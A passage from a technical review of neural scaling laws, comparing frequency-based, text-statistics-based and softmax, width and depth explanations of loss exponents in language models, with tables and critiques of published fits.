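|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The average error is 0.015, and all five measurements are slightly above the prediction. This is about as close as agreement gets in this field, but the row for 1.3 is weaker evidence than it looks. With that tail index, even the rarest of the 1,000 tokens should appear three or four times in the largest training set. A learner limited only by missing examples would have learned almost everything by then, and its loss would be falling much faster than a power law. Something else probably kept the loss high in the largest runs, perhaps the limited number of training steps. This problem doesn't arise at 2.1, because most training sets of that size would lack the rarest tokens.

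### The missing tail index

To apply this theory to real text, a forecaster needs the tail index of whatever language models learn. Word frequencies are easy to count, but their tail index is close to 1, which would make the data exponent close to zero. Hutter tested the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard compression benchmark. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at moderate sizes, but the true error fell faster than the fit at larger ones.

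Michaud and colleagues tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted correctly and confidently, and computed each token's gradient, which shows how a change in each parameter would affect the error on that token. Tokens with similar gradients presumably depend on the same skill, so the researchers clustered the tokens by gradient similarity. One cluster contained the next numbers in numerical sequences. If the clusters correspond to skills, the size of the kth largest cluster should fall as k^(−a).

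The measured tail index was 1.24. The losses of six models from the same family, Pythia, had given a parameter exponent of 0.083, which implies an index of 1.08. Michaud and colleagues considered the two values compatible because they put the uncertainty of the measurement at 0.2 or more. But the same uncertainty applies to the parameter exponent derived from the measured index, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes nearly every value fitted to language models. The exponent of 0.083 is also doubtful, because it nearly doubled when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the six Pythia models with an irreducible loss, which Michaud and colleagues had left out.

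In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) proves that Zipf's law leads to neural scaling laws under fairly broad assumptions. Using an estimate from the entropy of large text collections, he obtains a data exponent of 0.2 and a parameter exponent of 0.25. These are well above the values of Kaplan and colleagues and below those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Published exponents vary so much that he doubts any derivation of this kind can explain them all.

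If the parameter exponent is a − 1 and the data exponent is (a − 1)/a, then the data exponent must equal the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent, whatever the tail index a is. The table applies this rule to five published pairs of exponents. The last two rows are from Barkeshli and colleagues, who trained two-layer transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on web text under two parameterizations, or rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider.

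| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent implied by the theory | Data exponent fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Refit of Chinchilla's data, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Two-layer networks, standard parameterization | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Two-layer networks, maximal update parameterization | 0.501 | 0.334 | 0.408 |

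In every row, the fitted data exponent is higher than the theory allows. For the 2024 refit, the difference is more than four standard errors if the errors in the two exponents are independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Steps and data grow together in a run that uses each token once, so the two findings probably reflect the same failure.

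Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the number of patterns that a network can hold grow as N^γ, with γ at most 1. This lowers the parameter exponent to γ(a − 1) and leaves the data exponent unchanged. They measured a γ of 0.53 in their copying task. But matching the five rows above would require values of γ from about 0.34 to 0.85, and the theory doesn't predict γ for a given network. A forecaster would have to fit γ to a ladder, so the theory would no longer supply the parameter exponent.

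A deeper objection is to the assumption that skills are independent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) uses sequences generated from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, and those expand in turn. The rules at one level have Zipf frequencies. When a network was trained to classify whole sequences, its error stayed on a long plateau, then eventually fell with the exponent that Hutter's formula gives. When it was trained to predict the next token, as a language model is, the exponent depended on the hierarchy, and the rule frequencies affected only the local details of the curve. If language resembles these grammars, the frequency theory derives its exponent from the wrong property of the text.

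### What better data changes

Developers put a lot of work into filtering and selecting training text. Whether this work changes the coefficient or the exponent matters to forecasters, because only a change in the exponent compounds with scale.

The hope of changing the exponent goes back to Sorscher and colleagues' *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), which studied data pruning, the practice of scoring every training example for usefulness and discarding those with poor scores. They calculated the effect exactly for the perceptron, a very simple network, and found that with a good enough scoring method its error could fall faster than any power law, almost exponentially. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), they also beat the power law with modern image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

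*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), a reply, soon narrowed the claim by arguing that pruning by score fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, because the remaining examples no longer resemble the original distribution. In that range, most of the scoring methods did worse than choosing examples at random. This limitation is serious because the largest gains were supposed to come from heavy pruning.

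The frequency theory helps explain when data selection could affect the slope. Suppose curation changes the tail index of the training data to b, while the test text keeps its index a. The boundary of what the network has learned then advances as D^(1/b), and the loss on the test text falls as D^(−(a−1)/b). If a is 1.5, uncurated data gives an exponent of 0.33. Curation that makes rare material more common, lowering b to 1.2, would raise the exponent to 0.42. A filter that removes rare material and raises b to 2 would lower the exponent to 0.25.

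Zou and colleagues suggest the opposite, that pruning could improve the exponent by making the tail thinner. They didn't test this, and by this calculation it works only if the test text is pruned the same way. A developer who measures loss on filtered text might therefore see a better slope even though the model was learning rare material more slowly.

Noise should have a simpler effect, raising the coefficient and leaving the exponent unchanged. If half the tokens teach the network nothing, D tokens are worth D/2, and the same is true if noise doubles the number of times the network must see each fact to learn it. A second pass over the same text contains no new facts, so extra passes should lower the loss only to the level that the distinct tokens allow. A forecast for a run that repeats data would need the number of distinct tokens as well as the total.

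In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added a data quality score, Q, to the standard loss formula and tested it by injecting several levels of noise into the training data of translation and language models. The loss changed predictably with quality, and the modified formula also predicted the loss of runs they had left out of the fit. Moderate corruption did little harm because the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally with quality.

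If bad data counts as a smaller amount of good data, quality changes only the coefficient. With the refitted data exponent of 0.37, halving the effective amount of data raises the data penalty by about 29% at every scale. This suggests that noise affects the height of the curve and not its slope, but the evidence is weak because a formula that converts quality into an amount of data has the same exponent at every quality level. Fitting a separate exponent at each level would be a stronger test. The result is also little guide to the effects of filtering and curation, which change the mix of subjects and styles as well as the number of errors, and could still affect the slope.

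### Power laws without power-law data

Proponents of the frequency theory and their critics who study grammars both assume that the scaling curve reflects some structure in the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that, under the frequency theory, if K situations are all equally common instead of following Zipf's law, the unlearned share after D examples is e^(−D/K). This exponential falls much faster than a power law once D passes K.

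Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on data close to this case. They created a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 connections, and generated sequences by walking from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node was a token, and the network had to predict the next one. Most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, so neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law. The correlation between two steps of a walk decays exponentially with the distance between them.

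The loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. Separate curves, each with its own irreducible loss, were fitted across model sizes at each fixed amount of data and across amounts of data at each fixed model size. The exponents averaged 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves had a mean squared error about 7 times that of the power laws for model size and 24 times for data.

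They repeated the experiment with other graphs, and then with increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, using probabilities counted from a collection of educational web pages. More complex text came from small transformers trained on the same pages. All rows below are for two-layer transformers with the maximal update parameterization. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the separate fits. They leave out the uncertainty of each fit, for which Barkeshli and colleagues computed 95% intervals.

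| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 (0.13) | 0.68 (0.02) |
| Random graph, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 (0.13) | 0.75 (0.01) |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 (0.35) | 1.36 (0.24) |
| Graph with power-law connections, 8,000 nodes | 0.82 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.03) |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.05) |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 (0.06) | 0.47 (0.06) |
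| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 (0.09) | 0.46 (0.05) |
| Real web text | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.09) |

The results on random graphs show that a power law in the loss does not require a power law in the data. Graphs whose connections do follow a power law gave similar exponents, and the fit for model size was somewhat worse.

The frequency theory fails here because it treats every fact as either known or unknown. A network that predicts a random walk has to estimate probabilities, and those estimates improve gradually. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated that a program that counted transitions would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, whatever the frequencies. The exponent of 0.75 for 8,000 nodes is somewhat worse than the exponent of 1 that counting would give. Gradual estimation explains why a power law in data can appear without Zipf's law, but not why there is one in model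 size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks reach a given loss in fewer training steps, but leave the reason open.

The graph exponents are also not very stable. Within one family of graphs, the exponent for model size ranges from 0.67 to 2.44, and the values depended on a careful search for the best learning rates. In nearly all of the experiments, including those on language, the fitted constants changed with the range of runs included in the fit, so none of these values can be assumed to stay fixed in a forecast.

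The experiments are consistent with the weaker claim that the data influences the exponents. With the same architecture and training recipe, the parameter exponent was 0.98 for bigram text and 0.50 for real text, so halving the size penalty took twice as many parameters for bigrams and four times as many for real text. The data exponent changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.41, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as relatively stable at around 0.5. This fits poorly with the frequency theory, in which a change in the tail index should change both exponents. However, the bigram model is an imperfect test of that theory because it left out every pair of tokens that occurred five times or fewer, to save computation. This removed about three quarters of the distinct pairs, all from the tail of the distribution.

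Nearly all of the change in the parameter exponent, which Barkeshli and colleagues describe as monotonic, happens between bigrams and the one-layer transformer's text. The exponents for the two-layer transformer's text and for real text are nearly equal. Text from a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, and Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer network can't distinguish between them. Larger networks might therefore have shown a difference between generated and real text.

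The training method also affected the parameter exponent, which for real web text fell from 0.50 to 0.35 with the standard parameterization, a longer context and larger batches. That change is about three times as large as the gap between the exponents for the one-layer transformer's text and real text. Since bigrams and real text also had different exponents, a theory would have to account for both the data and the training method to predict these results.

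## Exponents derived from measured statistics of language

The frequency theory depends on a tail index for facts or skills, which nobody can count reliably. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta and colleagues instead calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They do this without fitting the learning curve, which plots loss against the amount of training data.

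The approach grew out of work on artificial grammars. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), Cagnetta and Wyart studied sequences generated by such a grammar, where the tokens are the bottom row of a tree of hidden symbols. Tokens farther apart correlate more weakly because their nearest shared ancestor tends to be higher in the tree. A learner can reconstruct the hidden symbols from these correlations, but it needs longer-range correlations to reconstruct symbols higher in the tree. In a small training set, sampling noise hides the weak long-range correlations, so a model trained on it can use only a short context.

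Cagnetta and Wyart found the expected relation between training data and usable context in two real texts, but they had no proof that networks trained by gradient descent learn this way. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives part of that proof by showing that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar layer by layer. The result applies to labelling whole sequences, not to predicting the next token as language models do. The 2026 theory of scaling exponents keeps the argument about noise but drops the grammar, so it needs no artificial model of the data.

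### Two measurements

Suppose that a predictor sees only the previous n tokens. The lowest loss it could possibly reach is the conditional entropy, H_n. This falls as n grows, because more context can only help an ideal predictor, and it approaches a limit H∞, the irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining gap follows a power law:

H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A large γ means that a few extra tokens of context remove much of the remaining uncertainty.

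The second measurement compares pairs of tokens. For each pair in the vocabulary, one counts how often the second token appears exactly n places after the first, and subtracts the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. In a story about a girl called Lily, for example, "she" probably appears five places after "Lily" more often than chance would give. The results fill a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The table's largest singular value, written ‖C(n)‖, measures the strength of its strongest pattern, and the theory assumes that this also follows a power law:

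‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

This β is a different quantity from the β in the standard loss formula, where the letter stands for the data exponent.

### From noise to an exponent

The derivation takes three steps. P is the number of distinct tokens in the training set.

1. A frequency estimated from P samples has a random error of order P^(−1/2), so four times the data halves the noise. A correlation at distance n becomes detectable when n^(−β) exceeds this noise, which takes a number of tokens proportional to n^(2β).
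2. Turning this around, P tokens reveal correlations up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues call n* the prediction time horizon. It is the longest context that the model can put to use.
3. If the model makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within n* and gains nothing from earlier ones, its loss is about H_n*. Substituting n* into the power law for H_n gives

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

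The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). With the values measured on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times the data and lowers the reducible loss by about 20%.

Step 3 implicitly assumes that a model quickly learns to use a correlation once it can detect it, but the model may still need much more data to use it well. Suppose that, once the correlation at a given distance is detectable, the leftover error at that distance shrinks as P^(−δ). Cagnetta and colleagues add up the leftover errors over all distances up to n* and find that the data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The simple formula therefore holds only if δ is larger than γ/(2β), so that the model quickly learns to use each new stretch of context and then needs more data to detect correlations at longer distances.

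### The predictions and their errors

The second text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table lists the measurements for both texts, with one standard error where the theory's paper gives it separately.

| Text | γ | Contexts used to fit γ | β | Distances used to fit β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 1 to 16 tokens | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 1 to 200 tokens | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
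| WikiText | 0.265 | 1 to 3 tokens | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 1 to 32 tokens | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The error in the last column comes from the usual rule for combining independent errors:

Δα² = (Δγ/(2β))² + (γΔβ/(2β²))²

Here α is the predicted exponent and Δ marks a standard error. Nearly all of the uncertainty in α comes from β, which contributes 0.0126 for TinyStories and 0.024 for WikiText. Within one standard error, halving the reducible loss on WikiText could take from 65 to about 390 times as much data.

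The WikiText value of β also depends on which distances are fitted. Correlations in WikiText decay as one power law at short distances and another at long distances, with a bump at around 10 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the short-distance power law, using six distances up to 32 tokens, because the usable context in their experiments lay in that range. This choice is sensible, but the predicted exponent is valid only while the usable context stays within the short-distance range. The theory implies that the learning curve should bend when the usable context grows past that range, which a larger experiment could check.

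### Testing the slope

To isolate the effect of data, Cagnetta and colleagues had to make sure that neither model size nor training time kept the loss high. Most of their models used the GPT-2 design and had about 98 million parameters. For WikiText they also trained models with 274 million and 600 million parameters, and checked at each amount of data whether a larger model did better. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes for each amount of data. The models passed over their training sets at least eight times, so P is much smaller than the number of tokens processed, which is D in the standard formula.

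They then took the lowest loss at each amount of data, across models with different maximum context lengths, and fitted a straight line to these losses on logarithmic axes. To see how far the power law extended, they fitted the line to the first five points, then the first six, and so on.

| Points in the fit | TinyStories, 95% interval | WikiText, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
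| First 6 | 0.179 to 0.189 | 0.134 to 0.169 |
| First 8 | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| First 10 | 0.163 to 0.181 | – |
| First 12 | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |
| Predicted, one standard error | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |

On WikiText the measured exponent agrees with the prediction when fitted to all eight points. On TinyStories the authors count agreement for fits to up to 10 of the 12 points. The intervals for 11 and 12 points still touch the predicted range, but their midpoints lie below it. The measured exponent falls steadily as the fit includes more points, from a midpoint of 0.186 for the first five, almost exactly the prediction, to 0.162 for all twelve.

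This drift could have several causes. The fit doesn't allow for the irreducible loss. Limited computing time also made the tuning least thorough for the largest training sets, which would have left those losses slightly too high. Or the theory may fail as the usable context gets longer. The published fits can't separate these explanations, and the last few points matter most for forecasting.

The predicted ranges are also one standard error on each side, while the measured ones are 95% intervals. At 95%, the predictions would run from about 0.16 to 0.21 for TinyStories and from 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText. The WikiText range contains the central prediction for TinyStories, so the measurement of β on WikiText is too rough to show that the two texts should have different exponents. The learning curves differ in the predicted direction over the first eight points, but two texts are a small sample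 for testing a theory in which the exponent depends on the text.

### Testing the whole family of curves

The theory also makes a separate prediction for each context length. A language model predicts every token in a passage, so its errors can be grouped by the number of earlier tokens, n, that it had seen. The average error for a given n is the n-gram loss, and plotting it against P gives one curve for each n. According to the theory, a context of n tokens becomes useful only after an amount of data proportional to n^(2β), and the curve eventually levels off at a loss proportional to n^(−γ). Dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should therefore make all the curves collapse onto a single curve.

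For GPT-2-style models, the curves collapsed on both texts, with two methods of encoding a token's position. This is stronger evidence than a single matching slope, because a wrong value of β would shift the curves for different n by different amounts. On both texts, the collapse became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its error range, but it was much less sensitive to γ. They judged the collapses by eye, and a numerical score would have made values of β easier to compare.

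LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured range of 0.82 to 0.94. β is a property of the text and can't change with the architecture, so the better collapse at 0.65 suggests that, for these models, the data needed to use a token n places back grows as about n^1.3, rather than the n^1.76 that follows from the noise argument.

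The paper notes that the slope of the LLaMA learning curve still agrees with the prediction of about 0.185, and it leaves the discrepancy to future work. But a β of 0.65 would give a data exponent of 0.25, so the two tests favour different values of β for the same models. This conflict could be an effect of the limited range of data, as the paper suggests, or two errors in the theory could be cancelling in the slope.

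### How far γ is independent of training

Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure β, but not γ. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and most long ones are too rare to count. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of eight-token sequences appeared only once in 529 million tokens of TinyStories.

Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated H_n with trained networks. A network that sees n tokens can't have an average loss below H_n, and its loss should approach H_n as the training set grows. They fitted γ to the losses of the model trained on the most data, using only the context lengths at which the loss had nearly stopped improving. On TinyStories these were the first 16 lengths. On WikiText only the first three had clearly converged, so they fitted γ to those and used a fourth to estimate the error, because three points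 leave almost no scatter to estimate it from.

The prediction avoids fitting the learning curve but still needs a well-trained model, which in these experiments came from the same series of runs as the learning curve. Both γ and the data exponent are slopes in the same table of losses, γ across context lengths and the data exponent across amounts of data. According to the theory, γ divided by the data exponent equals 2β, and β comes from counting alone. That relation could easily have failed, so the test isn't circular, but it is weaker than a prediction from text statistics alone would be.

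An undertrained model makes the curve of H_n look too flat and γ too small, because losses at longer contexts take the most data to converge. The theory would then predict too small a data exponent. A forecaster could guard against this by checking that γ stays the same when the training set doubles.

The best evidence that γ is a property of the text comes from TinyStories, where the 95% intervals for γ overlapped across the architectures tested. Das and colleagues, including Cagnetta, found that GPT-2, Llama and Mamba, which is not a transformer, converged to the same losses for sequences of up to 32 tokens. They treat these losses as close to the true entropy, but use the converged loss of 1.242 nats with a longer context only as an empirical reference. The networks could still share a weakness that keeps all their losses above the true entropy. The study did not retest the formula for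 the data exponent.

The stated error for γ also leaves out some of the disagreement between architectures. Cagnetta and colleagues say that the statistical error for one model can be smaller than the variation between models, and they used a wider range for γ when they checked the collapse. The error of 0.013 on the TinyStories prediction comes from the narrower range. Their February 2026 preprint had put γ at 0.34 for TinyStories, which gives an exponent of 0.19. The change is small, but it shows that γ depends on how it is fitted.

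### Learning within the usable context

The assumption of fast learning depends on the network more than the rest of the theory does. The authors expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models that count sequences, because these would need far too many examples of each long context. To test it on a GPT-2-style model, they measured n-gram losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the amount needed to detect correlations at that distance. Any further improvement should then come from better use of context that was already available. For each context length, they estimated the final loss, subtracted it, and measured the rate δ at which the remainder fell. Every value of δ was above the predicted data exponent, as the theory requires.

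This supports the assumption, but the comparison is biased towards the theory. The test subtracts a final loss before measuring δ, which makes a curve steeper, while the fits behind γ and the data exponent don't appear to subtract anything. A stricter test would treat all the fits the same way and cover longer contexts, since the slowest-learned distance sets the exponent.

In the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues, only the current token helps predict the next, so all of the improvement behind their data exponent of 0.75 must have come from better use of that single token. The general formula allows for this case, since δ then sets the exponent, but the theory provides no way to derive δ from the text. For an unfamiliar architecture, a forecaster would have to measure δ before trusting γ/(2β).

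On artificial grammars, convolutional networks can learn faster than γ/(2β) implies, because they apply the same weights at every position and so can pool evidence from the whole sequence. Cagnetta and colleagues don't know whether a similar speedup is possible for natural language. They suggest that many deep architectures form a single universality class with the exponent γ/(2β).

In *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド*, slides for a Japanese study group, Nakaishi (2026) reduces the theory to two premises: language models learn a structure as soon as its correlations become visible, and the statistics of language follow power laws. Nakaishi thinks the paper derives the exponent from these premises very successfully, but considers it a mystery why either holds.

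### Which loss the exponent describes

The derivation concerns the reducible loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues describe fitting γ and the learning curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes and do not mention subtracting an irreducible loss. Their rescaling of the n-gram curves also treats H_n itself as proportional to n^(−γ), which would be exact only if H∞ were zero.

The two omissions largely cancel in the test. If the loss after P tokens equals the entropy at the usable context, the slope of the loss against data must equal the slope of the entropy against context, divided by 2β. This holds for the total loss as well as the reducible loss, as long as both slopes cover the same range of contexts. The agreement between prediction and experiment is therefore still informative.

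An exponent fitted to the total loss understates the exponent for the reducible loss, so a forecaster who put the TinyStories exponent of 0.185 straight into the standard formula would probably predict too little improvement from more data. If half the loss were reducible, for instance, an exponent of 0.185 for the total would correspond to 0.37 for the reducible part, which happens to be the value from the 2024 refit of Chinchilla's data. The actual reducible share for TinyStories could be quite different.

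Measurements at longer contexts suggest that the irreducible part of the loss is large. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) reanalysed published measurements of how the losses of several language models fall with context length. The original study had found a very slow decline that matched no known elementary function. De Giuli fitted a formula with a separate term for irreducible loss and obtained decay exponents of 0.64 to 0.91. The highest was for Wikipedia, where the irreducible loss was 2.2 nats per token.

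These exponents correspond to γ, but they are two to three times as large as the values from TinyStories and WikiText. Using 0.91 in place of 0.265 for WikiText would raise the predicted data exponent from 0.14 to 0.48. That figure is unsuitable for forecasting, because De Giuli's data came from other models and tokenizers, and the fits put most weight on contexts much longer than three tokens. Four models tested on the same web text gave exponents from 0.64 to 0.79, so γ may depend on the model more than the short-context results suggest. The comparison does show that γ depends strongly on the range of contexts and on how the irreducible loss is treated.

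### From a few sentences to trillions of tokens

With the largest training sets in these experiments, the usable context reached a few tens of tokens by the paper's estimate, or about ten by Nakaishi's. That is long enough to cover grammar and some links between sentences, but not the structure of an argument or a long document. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

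WikiText contains about 130 million tokens. If the same β held throughout, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would extend the usable context by a factor of about 400, to between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens. But this β was measured only at distances of up to 32 tokens, and the decay in WikiText is known to change at longer range. The extrapolation would fail sooner for TinyStories, because most of its stories end within 200 tokens. Starting from a usable context of 30 tokens, about 30 times the data would extend it to the length of a story, and more data could not extend it further.

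The theory also gives no coefficient, because it drops constant factors at each step, including the exact signal-to-noise ratio at which a network can use a correlation. It doesn't cover model size either. A forecaster would still have to train a ladder of models to estimate the height of the curve, the irreducible loss and both constants of the size penalty.

Liu and Gore, who argue for a data exponent of one third, accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early part of language-model training. They suggest that the exponent depends on the data while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the loss curve steepens once the predictions are more confident. The TinyStories results don't show this steepening, since the measured exponent falls as the training set grows. But those fits use the total loss, including its irreducible part, which could hide the steepening.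 They also compare finished runs on repeated data, while Liu and Gore describe the loss during a single pass. Refitting the same runs with a separate term for the irreducible loss, and measuring γ in the same way, would remove the first of these differences.

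## Exponents fixed by softmax, width and depth

Cagnetta and colleagues argue that every body of text has its own data exponent. Liu and Gore think generic mechanisms fix the exponents and the text mostly changes the coefficients, in which case a forecaster could use the same exponents for children's stories, web pages and computer code. They propose three mechanisms, one each for the limits set by a model's training time, width and depth. Each mechanism comes from an earlier paper that the two wrote with colleagues.

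### Training time

At its last step, a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two candidate tokens, the one with the higher logit gets a probability of 88% if the logits differ by 2, and 99.3% if they differ by 5. A model must therefore produce widely spread logits to make a confident prediction.

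Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this step in a single-layer network. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights assigned probabilities to 128 possible outputs, and a "student" of the same design learned to match them. They varied the standard deviation of the teacher's logits from about 0.6 to 600. The student's loss fell roughly exponentially when the standard deviation was small. A large standard deviation made the teacher's distributions peaked, with most of the probability on one output, and the loss then followed a power law in training time.

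The student soon learns which outputs the teacher prefers, and after that it mainly has to increase the spread of its own logits, s. The exponent follows in three steps, provided that s is already large but still far below the teacher's spread:

1. For most inputs, the best output already leads by a wide margin and the error is negligible. What remains comes from near-ties, where the lead is too small for the student to be confident. The share of inputs that are near-ties is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
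2. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s².
3. A quantity that grows at the rate 1/s² is proportional to the cube root of time. Since the loss is proportional to 1/s,

loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is dynamic time, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much dynamic time. The data must have peaked distributions and include near-ties, but it does not have to follow a power law.

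The exponent is exact only in the limit. With a teacher spread of 100, Liu and colleagues calculated that the loss fell as s^(−1.15) and its slope as s^(−2.26), rather than the limiting s^(−1) and s^(−2). Those values would give a time exponent of about 0.35.

*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) solves a similar model that includes the random noise from training on small batches, and finds the same exponent for the loss. It also shows that the learning-rate schedule affects how fast the loss falls with the number of steps. If the learning rate shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the loss falls only as the inverse sixth root of the number of steps, although it still falls as the inverse cube root of τ.

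Next-token distributions in language seem peaked enough for the theory to apply. Chinchilla's original irreducible loss implies that the average uncertainty about the next token is at most 1.69 nats. Independent, normally distributed logits would need a spread of 6.87 to make the next token that predictable, which is above the spread of about 4.55 where the power law should begin. Real logits are not independent, so this is only a rough check.

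Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models at many points during training and fitted each model's loss with a power law in τ plus a constant. The exponents were close to one third, and the curves for different model sizes coincided once the constants were subtracted. The spread of the output logits grew at about the predicted rate at first, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling along the same power law. The derivation depends on that growth, so something else must have driven the later improvement. The researchers suggested that the weights were still rotating towards better directions, a process their solvable model cannot describe.

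Seven months later, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) proposed that the one-third exponent could come instead from the softmax in attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier token gets. In a toy network with two softmax functions, either one could produce the exponent. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, some attention logits kept growing with an exponent near one third late in training, while the output logits did not.

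They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's logits with a squared-error loss, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits settled, but some attention logits kept growing, and late in training the loss still fell as a power law with an exponent of one third. This rules out the output softmax as the only cause. Because the predicted exponent appeared even when the explanation had to come from another part of the network, measuring an exponent of one third is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Replacing the attention softmax in a real language model would be a more direct test.

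### Width

As a token passes through a transformer, the network represents it by a list of m numbers called the hidden state, where m is the model's width. Most models have a width of a few thousand at most, yet they have to represent more than 50,000 tokens and an unknown number of concepts. In a space of m dimensions there can be at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so many tokens and concepts have to share dimensions, which is called superposition.

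In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct it. Only a few features were active in each example, and some were active much more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a setting that normally shrinks the weights during training. Strong decay made the network drop rare features, while reversing the decay made it keep nearly all of them.

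When the network dropped rare features, the loss was their combined frequency. A tail index of a then gave a width exponent of a − 1, as in the frequency theory.

With strong superposition, the loss came from interference instead. Activating one feature produces a false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The squares of a unit vector's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a typical unrelated direction is about 1/m. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/m. The network's loss followed this law whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. Activating more features in each example raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

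This independence from the data has a limit. Only about m²/2 features can keep their overlaps small. If the frequencies are very skewed, the network concentrates on the common features, and most of the loss comes from the crowded rare ones. Liu and colleagues found a width exponent of roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so the exponent depends on the data again once the tail index a exceeds 1.5. Token frequencies have a tail index near 1, safely below 1.5. But a language model's features presumably include more than its tokens, and nobody has a reliable tail index for those features.

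In four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between the output vectors of different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size had a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so this exponent includes some of the benefit of depth. The paper also does not explain why language models show strong superposition without reversed weight decay.

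### Depth

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a network might use its layers. The layers could build up levels of abstraction, as when early layers handle grammar and later ones meaning. They could each take a small step along a smooth path. Or they could make many similar, imperfect attempts at the same transformation, whose errors partly cancel.

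The hidden states of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters showed little sign that each layer adds a new level of abstraction. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned the hidden state by a similar small angle, and the hidden states of simple tokens did not stop changing early. In deeper Pythia models each turn was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which fits averaging across layers better than layers following a smooth path.

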